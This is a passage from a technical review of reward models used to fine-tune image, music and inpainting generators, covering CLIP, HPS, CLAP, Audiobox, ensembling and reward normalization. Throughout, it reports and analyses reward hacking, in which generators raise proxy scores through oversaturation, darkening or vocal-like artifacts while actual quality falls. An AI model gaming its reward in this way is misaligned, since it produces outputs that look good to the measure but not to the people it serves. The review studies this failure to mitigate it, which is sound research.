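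The GenEval score followed the same pattern as in *DanceGRPO*, falling from 62.9 to 59.3 with HPSv2 alone and reaching 64.9 with HPSv2 and CLIP together. Wang and colleagues still saw artifacts in images from the model trained with both rewards, and concluded that adding the CLIP score reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

### What each reward can constrain

HPS-v2.1 reflects people's choices between images, so it can reward lighting, composition and detail that captions rarely mention, but it can also overvalue them. If people in the dataset tended to choose the brighter or more detailed of two images, HPS-v2.1 may keep rewarding brightness and detail well beyond what people would like. Xue and colleagues show FLUX's images becoming brighter and more detailed over 300 training iterations.

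The CLIP score can counteract this drift if the drift makes the image a worse match for its text. For example, an oily cup may look less like the pictures that web pages caption "a photo". If the prompt names no style, the text provides less information for detecting the drift. A separate experiment on a different type of generator also shows that a high CLIP score doesn't guarantee that the content is right.

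In *AR-GRPO*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained LlamaGen, which generates an image token by token, as a language model generates text. Their full reward combined CLIP and HPSv2 with MANIQA, which scores technical image quality, and a small vision-language model that rates realism. When they left CLIP and HPSv2 out of the reward, the average CLIP score still rose from 0.245 to 0.272, almost matching the 0.274 reached with the full reward. But GenEval fell from 0.306 to 0.225, whereas it rose to 0.324 with the full reward. The CLIP and GenEval scores come from different sets of prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but a model can gain in CLIP score while getting worse at drawing the right objects in the right numbers.

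The two rewards also share an origin, which limits what combining them can correct, because HPSv2 is a fine-tuned OpenCLIP model. The fine-tuning evidently changed a good deal, since training FLUX on HPS-v2.1 alone moved its HPS-v2.1 and CLIP scores in opposite directions. Adding the CLIP score is useful there because the two scores diverge, but if neither penalizes a defect, such as a malformed hand, their sum won't either. Rewards with a common encoder can still differ in some biases. Shen and colleagues found that HPSv2 and PickScore have opposite color biases.

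The more natural images may also have a simpler explanation. With two rewards, FLUX ended at an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.343 instead of 0.372, so it had moved less in the direction that made images oily. A run on HPS-v2.1 alone, stopped at 0.343, might look just as natural, but Xue and colleagues don't report that comparison. Slower progress doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because stopping early would probably leave the GenEval score between 0.659 and 0.561, and the two-reward model reached 0.687.

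### Normalizing before or after adding

The effect of a second reward also depends on how the trainer adds it. Suppose reward A is 1 if an image contains the requested object and 0 if not, and reward B is a preference score that barely varies.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Raw sum | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.30 | 1.31 |
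| Raw sum, normalized | −1.01 | −0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| A, normalized | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, normalized | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum of the normalized rewards | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the trainer adds the raw rewards and then normalizes the total, B hardly matters. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, state that in general each reward's weight in such a sum is proportional to its standard deviation within the group. Here the standard deviation is 0.5 for A and 0.005 for B, so A has 100 times the weight of B.

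DanceGRPO normalizes each reward first. With K rewards, image i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = Σₖ (rᵢᵏ − μᵏ)/σᵏ,

where μᵏ and σᵏ are the mean and standard deviation of reward k. B now counts as much as A. Image 2, which lacks the requested object, gets the same advantage as image 3, which has it, because image 2 scored 0.01 higher on B.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what causes the 0.01 difference. The original FLUX averages only 0.065 higher than Stable Diffusion v1.4 on HPS-v2.1, so a difference of 0.01 can reflect a visible improvement. It can just as easily come from noise or a slight bias toward saturated color. Normalization can't distinguish these cases because the standard deviation is the same in each.

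Raw sums aren't a safe alternative. During training, HPS-v3 scores for FLUX images can move by more than a point while CLIP scores move by a few hundredths, so the CLIP score would have almost no effect on the sum.

### Compressed scores and pairwise comparison

Wang and colleagues argue that dividing by a small standard deviation is a root cause of reward hacking in image generation. HPSv2 often gives nearly identical scores to images from the same prompt, and GRPO's division magnifies the trivial differences into what the paper calls an "illusory advantage".

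Training FLUX on HPSv2 alone kept raising the reward, but the images became severely oversaturated and collapsed at around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward, a general model that scores images, made the images unnaturally dark instead, and the damage appeared later. HPSv2's scores vary less within a group than UnifiedReward's, which fits the explanation, but the two reward models also differ in many other ways. As with the oily cups, the evidence for both kinds of damage is sample images shown next to a rising reward curve.

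Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, picks the better image in every pair within a group. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of the other images that it beats, and GRPO normalizes the win rates as it would any other reward. Eight images per prompt make 28 pairs, and computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step, up from 3.

| FLUX trained on | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
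|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

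Higher scores in the last three columns don't necessarily mean better images. All three held-out scorers rated the model in the HPSv2 row above the original FLUX, although it did worse than FLUX on both benchmarks and its images were oversaturated.

Wang and colleagues say that win rates help because they spread the rewards over a wider range. That can't be the full explanation, because GRPO then divides the rewards by their standard deviation. If the scores are evenly spaced, such as 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, the win rates give exactly the same advantages as the scores.

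The two methods differ when the scores are unevenly spaced. With scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.330, ordinary GRPO gives the top image an advantage of 1.73 and the others between −0.66 and −0.50. Win rates give −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Using win rates limits how much one extreme score can affect the policy, which is useful if that score comes from an exploit. But it also exaggerates the gaps among the three nearly tied images and gives the third a positive advantage.

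The experiment with win rates computed from UnifiedReward's own scores changed the method but kept the same judge. Converting the scores to win rates added 0.70 points on UniGenBench and 0.85 on GenEval. Switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14 and 2.40, respectively. Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilizing factor, and their sample images do show much less darkening after the conversion alone, but most of the benchmark improvement came with the new judge.

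A pairwise judge can also be biased. If it always prefers the more saturated of two similar images, the most saturated image wins every comparison. The paper tests robustness by flipping 10 percent of the judge's choices at random, which lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.92. Random flips don't consistently favor any feature that the policy could learn to exaggerate, so this test doesn't measure robustness to a consistent bias. The randomly flipped labels in Coste and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation.

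Adding a CLIP score to the pairwise reward raised UniGenBench to 70.02 and GenEval to 71.26, but PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score each fell slightly. Wang and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking in this run.

### Correlated, conflicting and quantized rewards

A later method for language models, GDPO (2026), also normalizes rewards separately. According to Bai and colleagues, it standardizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and normalizes the total again across the batch. In their view, its weaknesses are that an outlier or a rare pass on a pass/fail reward can give one output most of the group's advantage, and that two rewards that measure the same thing count twice.

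Their own method, RDPO, handles outliers by compressing large gaps between scores and mapping the results onto a normal distribution. It then removes the correlation between the rewards, a step known as whitening. If **A** is the vector of an output's normalized rewards and Σ their covariance matrix, RDPO computes

**W** = Σ^(−1/2) **A**

and adds up the entries of **W**.

For exactly two rewards this does less than it seems to. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the entries of **W** add up to

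(A₁ + A₂)/√(1 + ρ).

Whitening divides every output's reward by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. Whitening the sum of the HPS-v2.1 and CLIP scores therefore couldn't change which images the training favors.

With three rewards, whitening can change their relative weights. If HPSv2 and PickScore have a correlation of 0.8 and the CLIP score is uncorrelated with both, each preference score gets a weight of 1/√1.8, or about 0.75, while the CLIP score keeps a weight of 1. This is sensible if the preference scores agree because both favor saturated color. If they agree because both track image quality, whitening weakens the best signal. The covariance matrix is the same in both cases, so whitening can't distinguish them. Even when the correlation comes from a bias, whitening only reduces the bias's weight, since two identical rewards would still count for 1.41 times as much as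 one.

Bai and colleagues tested RDPO only on language models. On a smaller model, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, was 78.6 percent with GDPO, 81.3 with whitening added and 83.6 with the full method. The creative writing score fell from 30.1 before training to 24.0 with GDPO and 21.5 with the full method. The training also caps a preference reward when the output fails too much of a checklist, which prevents the kind of trade between images 2 and 3 in the example above.

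In *Learning to Credit the Right Steps*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) chose the reward weights separately for each image when training FLUX on CLIP, HPS-v2.1 and the LAION aesthetic predictor. Compared with the DanceGRPO baseline, the aesthetic score rose from 6.25 to 6.89, but the CLIP score fell from 0.268 to 0.262, and ImageReward, which was not used in training, fell from 1.10 to 1.02. The aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input, so this may be another case of a generator making images more attractive but less faithful to the prompt.

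For each image, their method looks for weights cₖ that are non-negative, add up to 1 and minimize

(Σₖ cₖAₖ)².

If one reward gives an image an advantage of 2 and another gives it −1, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 make the total zero, and the image has no influence on training. If the advantages are 2 and 0.5, all the weight goes to the second reward. The rule is conservative in much the same way as taking the minimum of an ensemble. An extra term relaxes it for unusual images with a positive total advantage. A separate set of weights gives more credit to the denoising steps that bring the image closest to its final form.

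The mixing rule alone raised the CLIP score to 0.279 and ImageReward to 1.13, but lowered the aesthetic score slightly. The full method reached a CLIP score of 0.307, an ImageReward of 1.20 and an aesthetic score of 6.60. Like the minimum, the rule can't protect against an error that all three rewards share. The evaluation probably wouldn't expose such an error, because three of its five image metrics were the training rewards and a fourth, PickScore, is also a fine-tuned CLIP model.

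Yuan and colleagues tried to make small score differences matter less. They kept the original CLIP and HPSv2 rewards and added quantized copies that can only be 0.5, 1 or 1.5. A slightly higher score doesn't change the quantized copy unless it crosses a threshold, but it still raises the total reward because the original is part of the sum. At a threshold, the quantized copy makes small differences matter more. The original scores were multiplied by 5, so a jump of 0.5 in the quantized copy adds as much reward as a difference of 0.1 in the raw score, which is larger than FLUX's entire HPS-v2.1 gain in *DanceGRPO*.

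Quantization didn't prevent reward hacking. Late in training, the reward kept rising while the images got worse, so Yuan and colleagues evaluated early checkpoints, at 300 steps for text prompts and 100 steps for a version that generates images from class labels. They don't report a run without quantization, so it's unclear whether it delayed the decline.

### HPS-v3 and CLIP in 2026

In *AdaGRPO*, Bu, Ling and colleagues (2026) paired CLIP with a newer preference model, HPS-v3, whose Qwen2-VL backbone makes it less closely related to CLIP than HPSv2 is. They trained FLUX on HPS-v3 alone and on HPS-v3 with CLIP. Their method selects prompts of medium difficulty for the current model and gives images extra credit for beating the model's recent average. The table shows results with AdaGRPO added to Flow-GRPO, another method for training image generators with GRPO.

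| Metric | Relation to the training rewards | Original FLUX | HPS-v3 | HPS-v3 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v3 | Training reward | 13.28 | 15.10 | 14.61 |
| CLIP score | Training reward in the last column | 0.390 | 0.370 | 0.395 |
| HPS-v2 | Fine-tuned CLIP model, predecessor of HPS-v3 | 0.307 | 0.332 | 0.329 |
| ImageReward | Built on BLIP, an image-text model like CLIP | 1.055 | 1.149 | 1.202 |
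| UnifiedReward v1 | Large vision-language model, like HPS-v3 | 3.601 | 3.551 | 3.634 |
| UnifiedReward v2, alignment | Large vision-language model, like HPS-v3 | 3.255 | 3.202 | 3.257 |
| UnifiedReward v2, coherence | Large vision-language model, like HPS-v3 | 3.655 | 3.677 | 3.642 |
| UnifiedReward v2, style | Large vision-language model, like HPS-v3 | 3.233 | 3.315 | 3.251 |

Training with HPS-v3 alone again lowered the CLIP score. UnifiedReward's alignment score also fell, so CLIP wasn't the only measure to show a weaker match to the prompt. Adding CLIP to the training reward restored both scores, but coherence ended below the original model's level. Bu and colleagues ran the same comparison with three training methods, each with and without AdaGRPO, and in all six cases coherence was lower with CLIP than without it. The differences are small and reported without margins of error, but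 they fit the view that adding a CLIP score protects the image's match to the prompt but not its coherence.

HPS-v2 is the least informative of the held-out metrics because it is related to both training rewards. ImageReward and UnifiedReward are more distant, though each is of the same general type as one of the training rewards. UniGenBench, with Gemini as the judge, is the most independent test. The original FLUX scored 59.9 overall, and training on both rewards raised this to between 61.2 and 63.3. Bu and colleagues report this benchmark only for the two-reward runs, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from CLIP. In all six runs, FLUX became worse at rendering text in images, with scores falling from 33.6 to between 27.3 and 30.8.

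## Text matching and production quality as joint rewards for music

The mix of a CLIP score and a human-preference score has a close counterpart in music. In *MR-FlowDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two text-to-music models using a contrastive CLAP score, which compares a clip with its prompt, a discriminative score for production quality, which ignores the prompt, and a reward for musical consistency. The models were Flow-400M, which they had trained themselves, and MelodyFlow, an existing model with a billion parameters. Both turn noise into audio in a series of steps.

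### The rewards and the choice of pairs

The CLAP reward comes from a version of CLAP trained on music. The production-quality reward comes from the predictor in *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (2025). This predictor was trained on human ratings of clarity, dynamics, frequency balance and similar properties, and gives scores from 1 to 10.

The consistency reward uses HuBERT, a model that learns without labels by filling in masked stretches of audio. Ziv and colleagues retrained it on the music that the generator had learned from and grouped its internal features into 1,024 clusters. For each moment t of a clip X, they convert the feature's similarity to each cluster c into a probability, and average the log of the largest one:

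reward = (1/T) Σₜ max_c log p(c | X, t).

A clip scores high if every moment is close to a familiar type of sound. Silence and noise can also score very high, so Ziv and colleagues put an upper limit on this reward when choosing clips.

To build preference pairs, the developers generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt. A pair enters the training data only if the same clip wins on all three rewards. Its lead must exceed 95 percent of the differences between clips on one reward, called the primary reward, and the median difference on the other two. The training data therefore has no pairs in which the preferred clip gives up some sound quality for a better match to the prompt, and the developers don't have to choose weights for the rewards. The final set has 30,000 pairs for each primary reward, and the policies are trained on it with DPO.

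During training, the prompt also includes the preferred clip's three scores. When the finished model generates music, the scores in the prompt are set to the 99th percentile.

### What each reward changed

Ziv and colleagues tested combinations of rewards on Flow-400M, using 1,000 held-out instrumental tracks. Three of their five metrics come from the reward models, including content enjoyment, another output of the Audiobox predictor. The other two are tempo spread, the standard deviation of the estimated tempo across 3.33-second windows, and Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which measures how far a set of generated clips lies from a set of real ones in an embedding space.

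| Rewards used | Production quality (a training reward) | Content enjoyment (same model as production quality) | CLAP (a training reward) | Tempo spread (lower is steadier) | FAD (lower is closer to real music) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58 | 6.90 | 0.33 | 7.77 | 0.78 |
| CLAP | 7.80 | 7.21 | 0.38 | 8.40 | 1.04 |
| CLAP, production quality | 8.33 | 7.47 | 0.35 | 8.06 | 1.99 |
| CLAP, production quality, consistency | 8.26 | 7.55 | 0.37 | 6.00 | 1.76 |
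| CLAP, production quality, enjoyment | 8.39 | 7.70 | 0.38 | 8.19 | 2.32 |

Training on CLAP alone raised all three reward-model scores but made the tempo less steady. Adding the production-quality reward reduced the CLAP gain by more than half. Adding the consistency reward then restored most of the lost gain and steadied the tempo.

The version in the last row replaces consistency with enjoyment. It has the best or joint-best score on every metric from a reward model, so a developer who looked only at those would choose it, but its tempo is less steady than the original model's. Ziv and colleagues ran no listening test on this version. Steadiness isn't the same as quality, since some music changes tempo on purpose, and they give no steadiness figure for real recordings.

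Without the rule that one clip must win on everything, production quality reached 7.99 instead of 8.26 and the tempo spread was 6.84 instead of 6.00, but FAD stayed at 0.76, about the original level. Longer runs without the rule had FADs between 1.16 and 1.52, so the rule isn't the only cause of the drift from real music.

Ziv and colleagues also trained on 32,000 pairs labeled by people and found results similar to those from 32,000 pairs labeled automatically. They compared the results using CLAP, the Audiobox scores and FAD, not by listening. Training on the human labels raised the CLAP and Audiobox scores, which suggests that these rewards partly reflect what people prefer.

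### Automatic scores and listeners

On MusicCaps, a public set of about 5,500 captioned clips, the picture was more mixed:

| Metric | From a reward model? | Flow-400M, before and after | MelodyFlow, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production quality | Yes, a training reward | 7.08 → 8.10 | 7.13 → 8.26 |
| Content enjoyment | Yes, same model as production quality | 6.50 → 7.18 | 6.69 → 7.72 |
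| CLAP | Yes, a training reward | 0.29 → 0.28 | 0.29 → 0.27 |
| Tempo spread | No | 9.09 → 7.57 | 8.01 → 6.11 |
| FAD | No | 2.70 → 6.47 | 4.96 → 11.26 |

The CLAP score fell slightly even though it was a training reward. Much of the production-quality gain may come from the prompts, since a version of Flow-400M trained to use reward values in its prompts reached 8.25 without any preference training.

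For the listening tests, Ziv and colleagues chose 100 MusicCaps prompts and asked four questions about each pair of clips. They collected five answers per pair to each question, or 500 answers per question. The net win rate, given here with 95 percent intervals, is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Comparison | Overall | Audio quality | Match to prompt | Musicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
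| Trained Flow-400M against the original | 25.0 ± 12.0 | 12.5 ± 12.4 | 24.1 ± 11.6 | 20.4 ± 12.3 |
| Trained Flow-400M against MusicGen | 2.2 ± 11.7 | 17.1 ± 10.3 | −2.9 ± 10.2 | 2.7 ± 11.3 |
| Trained MelodyFlow against the original | 16.7 ± 10.0 | 43.3 ± 10.5 | 1.9 ± 9.3 | 17.0 ± 10.3 |

Listeners preferred both trained models to the originals, which is much better evidence of improvement than the reward-model scores. The trained Flow-400M did only about as well overall as MusicGen, an open model from Meta, although its production-quality score was almost a point higher.

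Listeners also thought that training had improved Flow-400M's match to the prompt, although its CLAP score had dropped slightly. CLAP may measure the match poorly, or listeners may have judged the clip a better match because it sounded better.

The rise in FAD is harder to interpret. Cleaner music would lie further from the MusicCaps reference set, since many of its captions describe amateur or noisy recordings, but FAD also more than doubled on the high-quality in-house tracks. FAD measures a model's whole set of outputs, so it might rise if they all became more alike, which people can't detect when they hear two clips at a time.

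### Attributes on the wrong instrument

*Don't CLAP* (Cheng and Lerch, 2026) tested whether contrastive music-text models capture which attribute belongs to which instrument. The researchers annotated 400 ten-second recordings and wrote a pair of captions for each in two styles. The second caption in a pair swaps one property between the instruments. For example, "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" becomes "a clean guitar and a distorted piano". Other swaps exchange the lead and the accompaniment, or the order in which the instruments enter.

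The four models, including the music version of LAION-CLAP, scored the correct caption higher 43 to 52 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Individual results varied more. When lead and accompaniment were swapped, two models reached about 63 or 64 percent, while another reached only 34 percent.

Cheng and Lerch traced the failure to the text embedding. Swapping the attributes moved a caption's embedding by a median cosine distance of 0.007 to 0.030, depending on the model, while paraphrasing the caption moved it by 0.062 to 0.122. The embedding of the caption with the wrong meaning was therefore closer to the original than that of the correct paraphrase.

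A further test used 300 pairs of recordings edited so that only the order of entry differed. LAION-CLAP was right 50.8 percent of the time. Qwen2-Audio, a general audio-language model, did little better at 53.7 percent. It had scored 68 percent in the caption test, but it scored 64 percent there even without the music, by choosing the more plausible caption.

A higher CLAP score can still indicate that the requested instruments and style are present, but it is a weak measure of whether the distortion is on the guitar or the piano. Two clips that differ only in this way would get nearly the same CLAP score, so MR-FlowDPO's pair selection would probably drop the pair. If the pair did pass, the winner would depend heavily on the other rewards, which don't use the prompt.

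### Training on CLAP or aesthetics alone

*DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) trained a music generator on one reward at a time. One reward was an aesthetics predictor, which was trained on 2,301 ratings of 1,676 generated clips and doesn't take the prompt as input. Another was the distance between a clip and a collection of real music, measured in the embedding space of the generator's own audio encoder. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original on 2,185 prompts and in a listening test with 21 raters.

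| Reward optimized | Wins on predicted aesthetics | Wins on CLAP | Wins with listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 85.2% (training reward) | 52.2% | 60.2% |
| CLAP | 68.7% | 60.1% (training reward) | Not tested |
| Distance from real music | 78.3% | 50.9% | 61.0% |

Optimizing aesthetics improved the music for listeners, but by much less than the predictor indicated. Each rater compared 20 pairs per model, so each listener figure comes from about 420 judgments, too few for the difference between 60.2 and 61.0 percent to be meaningful. The clips lasted five seconds, too short for raters to judge much about structure.

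The model trained with CLAP as its reward won more often on predicted aesthetics than on CLAP score. The aesthetics predictor wasn't part of that reward, but it uses CLAP's audio encoder, so the two scorers could share errors. Across the rated clips, CLAP scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with human ratings.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) later found clearer conflicts in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, where they trained the small version of MusicGen with DPO on pairs ranked by a single scorer. Ranking by CLAP raised the CLAP score by 0.013 and lowered the average of the four Audiobox scores by 0.19. Ranking by Audiobox raised that average by 0.58 and lowered CLAP by 0.019. In Ziv and colleagues' ablation, by contrast, training on CLAP alone raised both Audiobox scores they measured, so the conflict depends on the generator and on which Audiobox scores are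 measured.

Despite CLAP's blind spots, its scores can show when a policy drifts away from its prompts. Wang and colleagues trained another generator, ACE-Step, on ratings from Qwen2-Audio. The Audiobox average and SongEval, a predictor of musicians' ratings, rose more than in any other ACE-Step run, while CLAP fell by roughly a quarter to a third. Of these three held-out scorers, only CLAP takes the caption as input.

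### How well music scorers agree with people

*CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared scorers with human ratings of 500 clips (the PAM dataset) and with human choices in 500 pairs (CMI-Pref). The table also includes TuneJury, a reward model trained on about 17,500 human comparisons (Kim, Lee and colleagues, *TuneJury*, 2026).

| Scorer | What people judged | Rank correlation with ratings | Agreement with choices |
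|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobox production quality | Musicality | 0.45 | 73.8% |
| SongEval | Musicality | 0.70 | 72.4% |
| TuneJury | Musicality | 0.61 | 71.4% |
| CLAP, music version | Match to prompt | 0.29 | 70.4% |
| CLAP, default version | Match to prompt | 0.45 | 62.4% |

The CLAP figures in the last column cover only the half of the pairs without an audio prompt, and which version of CLAP is better depends on the dataset. Three annotators relabeled all 500 pairs and agreed with the original labels about 75 percent of the time on both questions, so the best scorers are already close to the rate at which people agree with one another.

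This agreement may not hold for newer generators or for generators optimized against the scorer. TuneJury's agreement with public votes dropped to about 54 percent for battles from February and March 2026, after its training data ended, though some of those votes were also noisier. When Kim and colleagues adjusted the starting noise of a small generator to raise its TuneJury score, the reward rose from 0.16 to 0.40, but the clips moved further from a collection of real music and their CLAP score fell slightly. A weaker generator improved on all three measures when adjusted the same way. Neither result includes a listening test.

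*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a related project, shows one way a generator can exploit this reward. The generator learned from instrumental music labeled with TuneJury scores. When those scores came from the full recordings, they partly reflected whether someone was singing, and the generator learned to add vocal-like artifacts. Its FAD was 0.515, compared with 0.337 when the scores came from the instrumental parts alone.

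### Are the music rewards more independent than the image rewards?

The CLIP and HPSv2 scores come from closely related models. MR-FlowDPO's reward models were trained on more distinct kinds of data, namely pairs of music and text, human ratings of sound, and unlabeled music. This makes a shared bias less likely, although nobody has measured how strongly their errors correlate. HuBERT, however, was trained on the same music as the generator, so it may favor whatever is typical of that collection.

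The three rewards may agree more often than they would by chance, though the number of training pairs is only rough evidence of this. If the rewards were unrelated, about 0.3 percent of the 2.4 million possible pairs, or 7,500, would pass the test for each primary reward. Ziv and colleagues used 30,000. Prompts whose clips vary widely on every reward could also produce this excess.

Two other music rewards, *DRAGON*'s aesthetics predictor and TuneJury, use CLAP embeddings. Adding a CLAP score to either would combine two rewards that share an encoder, much as combining HPSv2 with CLIP does for images.

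Different encoders also help only with errors that more than one reward can detect. HPSv2 takes the prompt as input, so it could in principle penalize a mismatch that CLIP doesn't detect. In MR-FlowDPO, only CLAP takes the prompt as input, so the other two rewards can't compensate when CLAP's score doesn't reflect which instrument should be distorted.

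## Nine reward models compared on filling in missing parts of images

Averaging removes the most error when reward models make opposite errors. In inpainting, a model fills in a region that a user has marked in an image. Shen and colleagues studied this task and found two image scorers that seem to make opposite errors. Their paper, *Follow-Your-Preference*, compares nine public reward models, and an ensemble of all nine, under the same training procedure. In a 2026 extension, *Follow-Your-Preference++*, they investigate where the reward models' biases come from and try other ways of combining the scores.

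### From 16 candidates to one training pair

The researchers trained two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. BrushNet is a diffusion model with a separate branch for the masked image, and FLUX.1 Fill is the inpainting version of FLUX. For each prompt and masked image, the inpainting model filled the gap 16 times from different random seeds. The images that a reward model scored highest and lowest formed a preference pair for DPO.

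DPO needs the probability of each image, which is hard to compute for these generators, so the training loss uses denoising errors instead. Let ℓ(y) be the error of the model in training when it removes noise from image y, and ℓ₀(y) the error of the starting model. The loss is

−log σ(−β[(ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ₀(y⁺)) − (ℓ(y⁻) − ℓ₀(y⁻))]).

It falls as the model improves on the preferred image y⁺ relative to the dispreferred image y⁻.

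Six of the nine reward models are the image scorers from the first section. The other three are UnifiedReward, VQAScore and Perception Encoder, a newer contrastive model. VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. None of the nine was designed for inpainting. *PrefPaint* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had trained a reward model for this task on nearly 51,000 images with human preferences, but the comparison doesn't include it.

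The ensemble ranks the 16 candidates separately under each reward model and averages the nine ranks. This invented example has four candidates and two scorers with opposite tastes in brightness:

| Candidate | Rank from a scorer that favors bright images | Rank from a scorer that favors dim images | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well drawn, medium brightness | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary, very bright | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
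| Ordinary, very dim | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Badly drawn, medium brightness | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Training on the first scorer alone would push the generator toward bright images, and the second alone toward dim ones. Averaging their scores pairs the well-drawn image with the badly drawn one, which differ in quality but not in brightness.

### GPT-4's ratings of the trained models

GPT-4 was the main judge not used to choose the training pairs. It gave each result up to 40 points for aesthetic quality, 30 for structural coherence and 30 for the match to the prompt. All the models in the table had the same training settings. BrushBench and EditBench are inpainting benchmarks.

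| Pairs chosen by | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| CLIPScore | 79.7 | 57.5 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 81.6 | 58.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 |
| ImageReward | 80.3 | 57.8 | 84.2 | 67.8 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
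| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| HPSv3 | 80.6 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 68.1 |
| VQAScore | 78.9 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| UnifiedReward | 80.3 | 57.2 | 84.0 | 67.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 80.3 | 57.3 | 84.0 | 68.0 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The ensemble ranks second in three columns and sixth in the last. Its average gain over the untrained models is 1.5 points, about the same as PickScore's 1.6. Its advantage is that it trails the best single reward model by at most 0.6 points, compared with 1.1 for PickScore and 2.8 for HPSv2. That makes it a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know in advance which reward model suits the generator.

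Many of these differences are too small to interpret. In the extension, Shen and colleagues report that GPT-4's ratings of the untrained BrushNet have standard deviations of 0.4 on BrushBench and 1.2 on EditBench. HPSv2 leads the ensemble by 0.07 points for FLUX.1 Fill on BrushBench. The ensemble's sixth place may not mean much either, since the top six in that column are within 0.7 points of one another.

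An earlier study, *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025), selected images without any training by averaging their ranks under CLIPScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. On DrawBench, a set of varied prompts, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the FLUX images chosen by the ensemble at 88.2, those chosen by ImageReward at 87.1 and those made without a search at 84.3. But on T2I-CompBench, which tests colors, shapes, counts and positions, ImageReward alone beat the ensemble in all six categories. The paper attributes this to the aesthetic predictor, which had the same weight as the other two models but helped little on that benchmark and lowered some scores when used alone.

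### Rising reward scores and falling GPT-4 ratings

Shen and colleagues suspect that HPSv2 shares biases with other public reward models. They first compared rankings from six scorers on two benchmarks, leaving out CLIPScore, VQAScore and Perception Encoder as unreliable. For FLUX.1 Fill, the HPSv2-trained model ranked first or second in nine of the 12 comparisons. But GPT-4 also rated it highest, so its high rankings could reflect a real improvement. For BrushNet, the HPSv2-trained model ranked first or second in only four comparisons, two of which used HPSv2 itself as the scorer, and GPT-4 rated it well below the PickScore-trained model.

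The longer training runs are better evidence. Shen and colleagues increased the number of candidates per prompt and, separately, the number of training samples. When they used HPSv2 to choose the pairs, scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor improved with both increases, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. Only HPSv2 was used in training, so a developer using the other three scorers as held-out checks would have seen only improvement and continued training. If GPT-4's ratings were accurate, all four scorers were rewarding the same flaw.

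The ensemble did best in these longer runs, which Shen and colleagues attribute to its resistance to reward hacking. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, also differed between the runs. For BrushNet it was 10⁻⁵ with HPSv2, 10⁻⁶ with the ensemble and 10⁻⁷ with PickScore. The HPSv2-trained model may therefore have moved much further from its starting point in the same number of steps, giving it more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. For FLUX.1 Fill, the rate was 10⁻⁵ with the ensemble and 10⁻⁶ with HPSv2, so stronger training might explain part of the ensemble's lead. A fairer test would compare the models at equal distances from the starting model, as Gao and colleagues did for language models.

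On BrushBench, GPT-4 rated the ensemble-trained models with tuned settings at 83.1 for BrushNet and 87.6 for FLUX.1 Fill. The EditBench ratings are harder to rely on because, in the extension, Shen and colleagues report both 61.2 and 72.4 for the ensemble-trained BrushNet with the same learning rate and β. They don't explain the 11-point difference, which is far larger than any difference between reward models in the same column of the table.

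### Opposite tastes in brightness, detail and color

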